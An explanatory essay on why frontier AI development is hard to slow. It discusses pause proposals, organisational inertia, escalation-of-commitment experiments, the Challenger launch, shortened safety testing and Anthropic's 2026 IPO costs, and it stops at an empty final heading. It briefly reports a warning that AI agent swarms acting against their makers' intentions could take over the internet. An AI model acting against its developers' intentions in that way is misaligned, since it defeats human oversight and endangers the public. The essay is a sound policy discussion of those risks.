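# Why AI research is hard to slow: organisational inertia, business interests and motivated reasoning

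## What does slowing AI research mean, and what is said to stand in its way?

Slowing AI research means deliberately reducing how fast people develop more capable AI. It can range from a company delaying a product by a few months to a worldwide ban on a kind of system. Most of the debate is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models that exist or are in training at a given time. A few companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Chinese developers some months behind.

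The question of why AI research is hard to slow arises because people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe keep building it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023), but his company kept working on stronger models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents acting against its makers' intentions might be able to take over the entire internet. He asked the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. That autumn METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was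 improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

Observers disagree about how to interpret this behaviour. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, saw Anthropic's warnings as a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend the rules to its own advantage. Albergotti himself thought the company's leaders were sincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thought its employees were sincere but the company was hypocritical. If Sacks is right, there is little to explain, since people who do not believe in a danger have no reason to slow down for it. The behaviour is puzzling only if many of the people giving the warnings believe them.

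### What a delay delays

The first and longest stage of making a frontier model is pretraining. Engineers train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the billions of numbers that make up the model. This takes weeks or months on many specialised chips. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing a program that works. The company then tests the model, adds safeguards and releases it. Altman said that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, GeekWire reported.

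The simplest form of slowing is to delay a release, which any company can do alone. Anthropic did so in the summer of 2022 with the first version of its chatbot Claude, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But delaying a release does not necessarily slow research, because staff can still use the finished model inside the company, including to help build its successor. Musk made the same distinction in September 2026, saying, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

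A pause is a temporary halt to a stated activity, such as a training run. A company can pause its own runs, and a government could order a pause for everyone. Every later stage depends on pretraining, so pausing it delays the whole sequence. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks in November 2026, and Amodei could call that delay substantial because American companies are, by his estimate, rarely more than a few months apart.

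Pacing means limiting the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match, without stopping it. One company can pace itself, but its rivals will keep advancing the frontier unless they do the same. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, though he concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Governments would have to impose a ban, and a worldwide ban would require a treaty or something close to it. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for an American law that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

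In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, also counted a general fall in funding and a shift of effort from riskier to safer work as slowing. On her account, investors, chip makers and individual scientists, as well as companies and governments, can slow the field by declining to supply it.

### Inertia, interest and belief

Organisational inertia is the tendency of an organisation to keep its goals, routines and plans when circumstances change. By the time an AI company has doubts about its next model, it has hired the teams, reserved the chips and told customers what to expect. The work then continues unless somebody decides to stop it. A related tendency, escalation of commitment, is to put more into a failing course because one chose it or has already paid for it. Neither requires greed or a mistaken view of the danger, so a training run might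 still start on schedule even if everyone at the company privately favoured a delay.

Business interests are a more visible obstacle. A company that waits loses revenue, and perhaps customers, staff and investors, to competitors that do not. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimated that holding back Claude in 2022 probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. An executive under this pressure may see the risk accurately and still decide that the company cannot afford to act on it.

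Motivated reasoning enters earlier, when people judge the risk itself. It means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The motive need not be financial. Among people already worried about AI, Grace encountered the hope that it would arrive in time to save their own generation from death, the appeal of a deep intellectual problem, a dislike of looking like a Luddite, and discomfort at obstructing other people's projects. She presents these only as things she has heard in conversation with people around her. A selection effect can also make a group too relaxed without anyone reasoning badly. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build tend not to apply for jobs building it, or they leave, so those who remain are less worried.

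The race between rivals is a separate obstacle from inertia, business interests and motivated reasoning. A company free of all three might still press on if it believed that a less careful developer would otherwise overtake it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it. In the dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In practice the race overlaps with business interests, because much of what a company loses by waiting goes to its competitors. But a company with no rivals would also forgo revenue by waiting, and a charity could fear being overtaken even if it had no revenue to lose.

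The right remedy depends on the obstacle. An enforceable agreement that covered every developer would end the race but would not remove inertia or bias. Companies should welcome such an agreement if the race is the only obstacle, so if they rejected one that they believed would hold, something other than the race would have to explain their refusal.

### The 2023 letter

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would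 use the time to write shared safety rules. Other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on sale.

Musk signed the letter, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed (Fortune, 2023). The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Altman did not sign, and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Musk told a conference that June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

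No laboratory paused in response. In May, Google's chief executive said that Gemini, the company's next flagship model, was still in training (AIwire, 2023). A year after the letter, its organiser, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. However, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5, and in May he told the Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the signatories asked, for its own reasons, while it kept building products on GPT-4.

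The Future of Life Institute suggested in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the laboratories would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It gave no evidence that the laboratories wanted a pause. Amodei has since said that he thought a pause made little sense at the time. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra months, when the models were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that safety researchers needed to study.

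### The case against slowing

Some people who keep building AI have concluded that slowing would do harm, and their reasons deserve as much attention as their motives. The most direct reason is that delay would postpone AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, people will die in each year of delay who could have been saved. Grace, who leans towards slowing, illustrates how large the harm might be with American regulators' ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, though nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved. Aguirre answers that narrower, more controllable systems could deliver the benefits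 of AI without ever larger general ones. This is possible, but he asserts it more than he shows it. The objection also grows stronger as the delay gets longer, so it counts much more against a permanent ban than against a six-week pause.

Competition with China is another stated obstacle. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and he argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute responded to this worry by saying that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up. By Amodei's figures, a six-month pause by American companies alone would now use up at least half of the lead and possibly all of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the underlying assumption that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the rest. They also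 point out that whether a rival races depends partly on what it sees other countries doing.

People on every side worry about concentration of power, but they disagree about whether slowing AI research would make it worse. The effect would depend a good deal on who ran the slowdown. Sacks suspects that slowing is a way for the leading companies to write rules that suit them. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, similarly complains that rules only firms with large legal teams can follow would shut out newcomers, and that nobody has explained who would restrain the officials in charge. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to protect an American monopoly, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The signatories of the 2023 letter, by contrast,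 wanted a pause partly because they did not think unelected technology executives should be making decisions about AI development.

A more technical objection is that safety research needs powerful models. Findings from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong ones may help with the research, so slowing frontier development could also slow safety work. This is an argument against stopping early, and it weakens once models are informative enough to study. Amodei saw no use in 2023 for the time a slowdown would provide, but in 2026 he wants that time because, he says, models have reached that point.

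However, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only the point about authoritarian states has much to do with feasibility. His argument depends mostly on the claim about safety, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this claim without really arguing for it. That criticism of the passage is fair, though the claim may still be true.

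### What counts as an obstacle

If someone can have honest reasons to continue AI research, then the fact that they continue is not by itself evidence of inertia, greed or bias. A force counts as an obstacle to slowing only if it changes the decision of someone who has reason to slow, or who would have reason to slow without that force. The second condition covers motivated reasoning, which can remove a person's reason to slow before they face any decision. This condition is harder to apply because it requires judging what someone would have believed with less at stake.

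Several familiar examples look weaker under this test. If Amodei sincerely saw no use for a pause in 2023, and would have thought the same with no company to run, then no obstacle kept Anthropic from pausing. Altman endorsed licensing for some AI models before the Senate in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Commercial interest could explain that change, but so could a new party in power, more worry about China, or second thoughts about licensing. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is evidence in the other direction, because the company had a reason to wait and acted on it despite having a great deal of money to lose.

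A memo in which a manager calls a delay wise but rejects it to meet a launch date would be better evidence. So would an experiment in which people with the same information judge a risk to be less serious when they stand to gain from taking it.

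## Why do organisations carry on after the reasons for a course have weakened?

Since at least the 1970s, social scientists have studied why organisations persist with failing or dangerous projects. Some of their explanations concern an organisation's structure and equipment, which would hold it to its course even if all its managers were replaced. Others concern the people who chose the course. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI, and some of the best-known findings have not held up well.

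### Structural inertia

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the theory of structural inertia in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Their theory starts from the premise that customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that deliver the same quality every time and can explain how they reached their decisions. An organisation that can do neither tends to lose support and close.

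To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to keep the same structure from day to day. In a later study of the theory, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain that organisations do this by formalising their goals and standardising their activities, which also makes both harder to change. As less reliable organisations close, more of those that remain are resistant to change. This selection can produce inertia even if no manager prefers it.

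Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as having high inertia if it reorganises much more slowly than conditions around it change. A company that needs a year to change course might therefore count as flexible in shipbuilding and as very slow in AI.

They also distinguished an organisation's core from its periphery. The core consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. Changing any of these is dangerous, because staff have to learn new roles while the old routines stop working, and for a time the organisation is about as likely to fail as a new one. Managers who see this danger have a good reason to leave the core alone.

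If the theory applies to AI companies, a long halt would be much harder for them than a short delay. A company that gave up building stronger models would have to change both its main technology and its marketing strategy, whereas holding back one model for six weeks would leave both intact. However, Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age, and OpenAI dates only from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. OpenAI also made a large change to its core within a few years, when it turned from a nonprofit laboratory into a mass-market business. Applying the theory here is an analogy, because Hannan and Freeman wrote about selection in large populations of organisations and only a few companies build frontier models.

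### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes studied what builds up around a technology, such as expertise and factories. In *Technological Momentum in History* (1969), he followed a group of German chemical engineers who specialised in making hydrogen react at very high pressure. Before the First World War, they had used this method at the chemical company BASF to make ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser and explosives. The war created enormous demand, and BASF built large plants to meet it.

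Peace removed much of that demand but left BASF with the plants and with engineers who knew how to run them. The company looked for other uses for the method and applied it to making methanol, then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s, oil was so cheap that synthetic petrol could not compete commercially. IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined in 1925, persisted anyway, and in December 1933 it signed an agreement in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price and a market for the fuel. Hughes thought that the company's commitment to the technology helped draw it towards the regime.

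Hughes later extended the idea to electricity networks. A mature network includes power stations and cables, but also equipment makers, banks that have lent to it, university departments that train its engineers, and people whose skills would lose their value without it. These people and organisations all have reasons to keep it growing. Hughes argued that people can shape a system fairly easily while it is young, and that as it ages it does more to shape the society around it. He thought a strong enough outside force could still redirect an old system despite its momentum.

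AI development has acquired a similar following of specialised researchers, chip suppliers and data-centre builders. A company that lost confidence in its next model would still employ people whose careers depend on training such models, and they would probably look for another one to train. The German case also shows how hard it is to separate momentum from business interest, because business interest alone could explain why IG Farben kept making petrol once the state had guaranteed a price.

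### The Collingridge dilemma

If commitments build up over time, the best time to change a technology is early. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol. When concern about exposure to low levels of lead became serious, manufacturers were already designing engines for high-octane fuel, and refiners were adding lead to make it.

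Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By this standard, how a company releases an AI model matters a great deal. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own computers, though customers may suffer, but it cannot take back the copies once it has let anyone download the model.

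Amodei's changing view of a pause follows the dilemma fairly closely. By 2026, when he thought models were advanced enough for extra time to be useful, far more people and businesses depended on AI. The fit is imperfect because people had warned of AI's harms well before the systems that now cause concern existed, but disagreed about whether to believe the warnings. Whether harms are unforeseen or disputed, a technology becomes harder to change while people wait for conclusive evidence.

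### Staw's investment experiment

Escalation of commitment would work through individual decision-makers. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested it on 240 business students, who played a financial officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would receive $10 million for research and development. The others read that another officer had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results. Some saw the funded division recovering while the other declined, and the rest saw the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

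Students who had made the first choice themselves and then saw it fail gave that division about $13 million of the new money, more than any other group did. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that they spent more in the hope of proving they had been right.

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 400 people recruited online in 2018 and reported partial support for Staw. The table shows how much of the $20 million each group gave, on average, to the division that received the first investment.

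| Who made the first choice, and how it turned out | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, bad results | $13.0m | $8.4m |
| Participant, good results | $9.2m | $11.5m |
| Another officer, bad results | $9.4m | $7.0m |
| Another officer, good results | $8.4m | $9.0m |

In both experiments, people gave more money to a division they had picked themselves. Staw's students gave more after bad results than after good ones, but participants in the replication gave less. In the replication, picking the division themselves raised the amount people gave by about $2.5 million after good results and about $1.4 million after bad ones. Self-justification does not predict the larger increase after good results, since someone whose choice has succeeded has nothing to justify. A simpler explanation is that people who picked the consumer division thought it was the better business and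 still thought so later.

Other attempts to replicate Staw's finding have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who instead put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that failure and a 2022 attempt with mixed results.

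Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek had raised doubts about escalation much earlier, in *Escalation Bias* (1993). They moved the task from research spending to advertising and product design, and ran seven comparisons. People reinvested an average of 54 per cent of the money after bad results and about 55 per cent after good ones. In five of the seven comparisons they gave less to a failing choice than to a successful one, and the researchers found little sign of escalation overall. The experiments cannot show whether responsibility for the first choice matters, because every participant had made that choice themselves. But they are evidence against the stronger claim that failure itself attracts money.

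The money in these studies is also imaginary. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested the effect of personal responsibility when the decision has real consequences. Real consequences could make people more careful, or give them more reason to justify their earlier choices.

The evidence is more consistent for a related tendency, the sunk-cost effect, in which people are more willing to continue a project once they have spent money on it. According to *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, the results of published experiments are broadly consistent in showing that past spending increases commitment, though the earlier studies gave little indication of how much.

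For AI companies, these experiments suggest at most that an executive who started a model programme will probably judge it more kindly than a newcomer would. There is little reason to think that bad news would make that executive spend more on it. One remedy would be to have someone else decide whether the programme continues. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon examined this separation of responsibilities inside a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. An AI company could apply it by giving the release decision to people who had no part in approving the training run.

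### When finishing makes sense

Continuing with a disappointing project is not always a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students lacked the information for a sound economic decision, and that a rational investor could have justified investing in either division. A manager might also expect research to lose money for years before it becomes profitable. Studies of this kind show that people treat failing and successful projects differently, but they do not show that people choose badly.

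It can make sense to finish a project even if starting it was a mistake. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on a factory that it expects to bring in $130 million. After spending $80 million, it learns that the factory will bring in only $40 million. The project will now lose $60 million overall, but spending the remaining $20 million will still bring in $40 million, so finishing leaves the company $20 million better off than stopping and recovering nothing. The $80 million is gone either way, so the choice should depend only on the value still to come, the cost of finishing, and whatever the company could recover by stopping.

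The same reasoning applies to a nearly complete training run. On money alone, finishing will often be the better choice, even for a company that regrets having started. But if new tests suggest that the model is dangerous, the expected harm also belongs in the calculation, because it has yet to happen. A company might leave out much of that harm because it would fall on other people. Finishing would then be bad for the public but rational for the company, and the obstacle to stopping would be business interest. An outsider who sees only that the run continued cannot distinguish this from escalation.

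### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its two booster rockets through a joint that a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and the managers responsible for them at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had known about problems with the joint for years.

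After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found for the first time that hot gas had eaten into an O-ring. The design did not allow for any such damage. They investigated, concluded that the ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and noted that a second ring sat behind it. The shuttle kept flying. When damage became more frequent in 1984 and 1985, engineers and managers analysed it again and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

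In January 1985 a shuttle launched after an unusually cold spell, with its booster joints at about 53°F (12°C), and more gas got past the seals than on any earlier flight. After a flight that April, engineers found that gas had burned through one O-ring and damaged its backup. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches that July, then waived it before each one. The same month Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that people could die if the joint failed. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals, but flights continued while it worked.

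The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was far colder than for any previous flight. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA and recommended waiting until the joints had warmed to at least 53°F. Mulloy attacked their reasoning, and another senior NASA manager said the recommendation appalled him, though he added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The engineers' case had a weakness, because gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F. They believed cold made the problem worse but could not prove it with the data they had.

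Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call to recommend a launch. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the disagreement.

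Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof was reversed that evening. A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but the engineers felt they had to prove that it would fail. This reversal matters most when the data are poor, because weak evidence of danger is normally enough to stop a launch but is not enough when critics have to prove the danger.

After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that the rules had allowed the danger to grow. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules to meet the schedule. Each time the shuttle's O-rings were damaged, engineers used approved methods to show that the risk was acceptable, and the next review started from that judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation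 of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what they once saw as a departure from what they expected. On her account, the launch decision followed from years of small steps, each of which seemed reasonable to the people who took it.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, rejected this reading in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought Vaughan had wrongly explained the decision by culture rather than power, and that managers under pressure to launch had simply overruled engineers who objected. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had also concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly's written warning is further evidence against Vaughan's reading, because it shows that he had not come to see the damage as normal.

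Vaughan's account fits the years before 1986 better than it fits the final evening. In those years engineers and managers agreed to flight after flight with damaged seals, which no single overruling explains, and Boisjoly's own company was still certifying the boosters after his warning. During the private discussion on the final evening, however, the engineers stated their objection clearly and managers set it aside. Inertia explains why the flights had continued until then, but the decision to go ahead that night looks more like managers using their authority in a customer's interest.

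NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The accident investigators saw the same pattern that Vaughan had described. She helped them prepare their report, so their conclusion supports hers but is not fully independent of it.

### Launch dates and safety testing at AI companies

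The closest parallel in AI is the time that companies allow for safety testing before a launch. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, down from several months in the past. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3, a reasoning model. One of them told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. METR noted that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before its release, and that more effort might have revealed greater abilities.

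Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, disputed the implication, saying that the company had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Financial Times also reported that some tests used earlier versions of a model rather than the one released to the public. OpenAI replied that those versions were basically identical to the final one.

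The reply about automation is plausible, and a comparison with the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs less new testing, and a set of questions that once took people weeks to run can take a program only hours. Automation helps less when testers are looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for. The number of days alone is not enough to judge how much OpenAI's testers missed.

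In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o, its flagship model of May 2024, into a single week. Employees said the company sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI set the launch date first and fitted the testing around it. That would not mean that the release was unsafe, or that OpenAI ignored a warning from the tests.

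Both reports concern one company and rely heavily on unnamed sources. They are direct evidence of pressure on testing time, but they do not establish that deviance has become normal at OpenAI. Establishing that would require records of the company accepting an unexpected hazard in one model and then using that decision to justify accepting a larger one in the next. NASA's engineers could also inspect a damaged ring after each flight, whereas a test that misses a dangerous ability leaves nothing to inspect. A run of uneventful releases after short tests might mean that the tests were good enough or that the company was lucky.

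The evidence on reserved computing time is weaker still. AI companies commit to chips and data centres long in advance, and an idle reservation costs much the same as one in use, so a training slot could pressure managers as a launch window does. This is an inference from how the contracts work, and no published record shows booked chips leading a company to start a run it thought unwise. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining shows that a company can move such a date when its leaders want to.

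## What does it cost an AI company to slow down?

An AI company that delays its next model keeps paying for its chips, and may lose sales, customers, staff and the goodwill of investors. The most detailed public record of these expenses and risks is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. American law requires a company to publish a prospectus, containing its accounts and the risks to investors, before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic added its third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range on 10 November. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which the company was due to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

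### Sales that depend on new models

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo's (2026) report on the amended filing, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nearly all of it came from AI. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

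The 80 per cent figure measures how fast Anthropic's customers switch to new models, not how much revenue the company would lose if it released nothing for six months. Anthropic releases models often, and customers tend to move to the newest one. Without a new model, many would presumably have kept using the old one. How many would leave for a competitor depends on what competitors offer in the meantime.

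A three-month delay could use up most of the lead that lets Anthropic charge more than its cheapest rivals. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

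Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of what a company loses when its models compare badly with others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company struggled for a time because users disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Revenue growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Weaker models seem to have reduced Anthropic's growth but lost it little of its existing business. This is weak evidence about slowing down, though, because Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the quarter. Growth also usually slows as a company gets larger, and a shortage of chips may have held sales down, since Anthropic had more demand than its computers could serve.

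### Customers and staff who might leave

About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Both companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, and SpaceX has a competing model, Grok. Losing either customer would hurt Anthropic far more than losing a few hundred small firms.

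In September 2026, talk of pacing made some startups that buy AI models uneasy, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Larger buyers had reason to worry too, because many financial advisory firms had built business plans around steady improvements in AI, as Randall (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Worried customers may not leave, though, and they would have less reason to if every supplier slowed at once.

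Anthropic told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less restrained rivals, Yeni Şafak reported. The warning comes from 93 pages of risk factors, in which lawyers list almost anything that could go wrong so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. It is good evidence that Anthropic sees how caution could lose it business, but it is not a forecast and includes no estimate of the loss.

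Mowshowitz interprets another part of the filing to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to speed up the development of their successors. On his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, a delay would reduce Anthropic's sales during those months and also give it its best research tool later, which would delay every model after that.

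There is less evidence that a company would lose staff by slowing down. Anthropic listed the loss of key employees among its risks, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSAT, but almost every company does the same. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models could move to a rival if their employer stopped building them, though researchers can also leave because their employer won't stop. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Randall.

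### Contracts for chips and servers

Anthropic has committed to paying for computing capacity many years ahead. Its October filing left the total blank, so early press reports differed widely. Yeni Şafak reported at least $417 billion in commitments since late 2025, owed whatever happened to the business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cited an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. That share is about $414 billion, close to Yeni Şafak's figure.

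The November filings gave much larger totals: $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. These include equipment leases, newer deals and contracts that Anthropic may never have to honour in full. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) put the part that was conditional, or that Anthropic or a supplier could end, at about $213.8 billion. Roughly half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, and the rest as late as 2045.

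*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes each of the contracts. The largest as of the October filing are listed below.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2bn | five-year leases | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
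| Google | at least $114.5bn | July 2033 | No, unless Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | April 2036 | No, unless Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | May 2033 | No, unless Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon for a quarter is the same whether or not it releases a new model. Such payments make a delay harder to bear because most customers pay by use, so revenue can fall quickly while the bills stay the same. NDTV Profit reported Anthropic's warning that slower growth than it expected could leave it short of cash and at risk of default.

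Anthropic might not waste many chips by pausing a training run. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as a single pool for all kinds of work, and says that customers want more than it can supply. During a pause, it could give some of the chips to paying customers. It could also cut back on short-notice rentals, which cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter at prices well above those in its long contracts. A pause might therefore recover part of its own cost, at least until customers began to leave for newer models. Holding back a finished model would free far fewer chips, because the training is already over.

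### What investors expect

Investors bought Anthropic's shares expecting rapid growth. Some had valued the company at about $2 trillion in August 2026. By early November, large investors were pressing for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. They cited nervous markets, political hostility to data centres and doubts about when AI spending would turn a profit, rather than any fear that Anthropic would be too careful.

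Some investors seem to dislike slowing. AI-related shares fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, according to Randall. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors would not necessarily mind talk of slowing, but would mind if the companies actually stopped buying computing power and training models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some buyers might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

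Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a special share, so other shareholders have little direct power to object to a slowdown (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Investors can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its staff's shares. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The shares still closed 17 per cent above their offer price, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a costly delay.

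### A three-month delay, worked through

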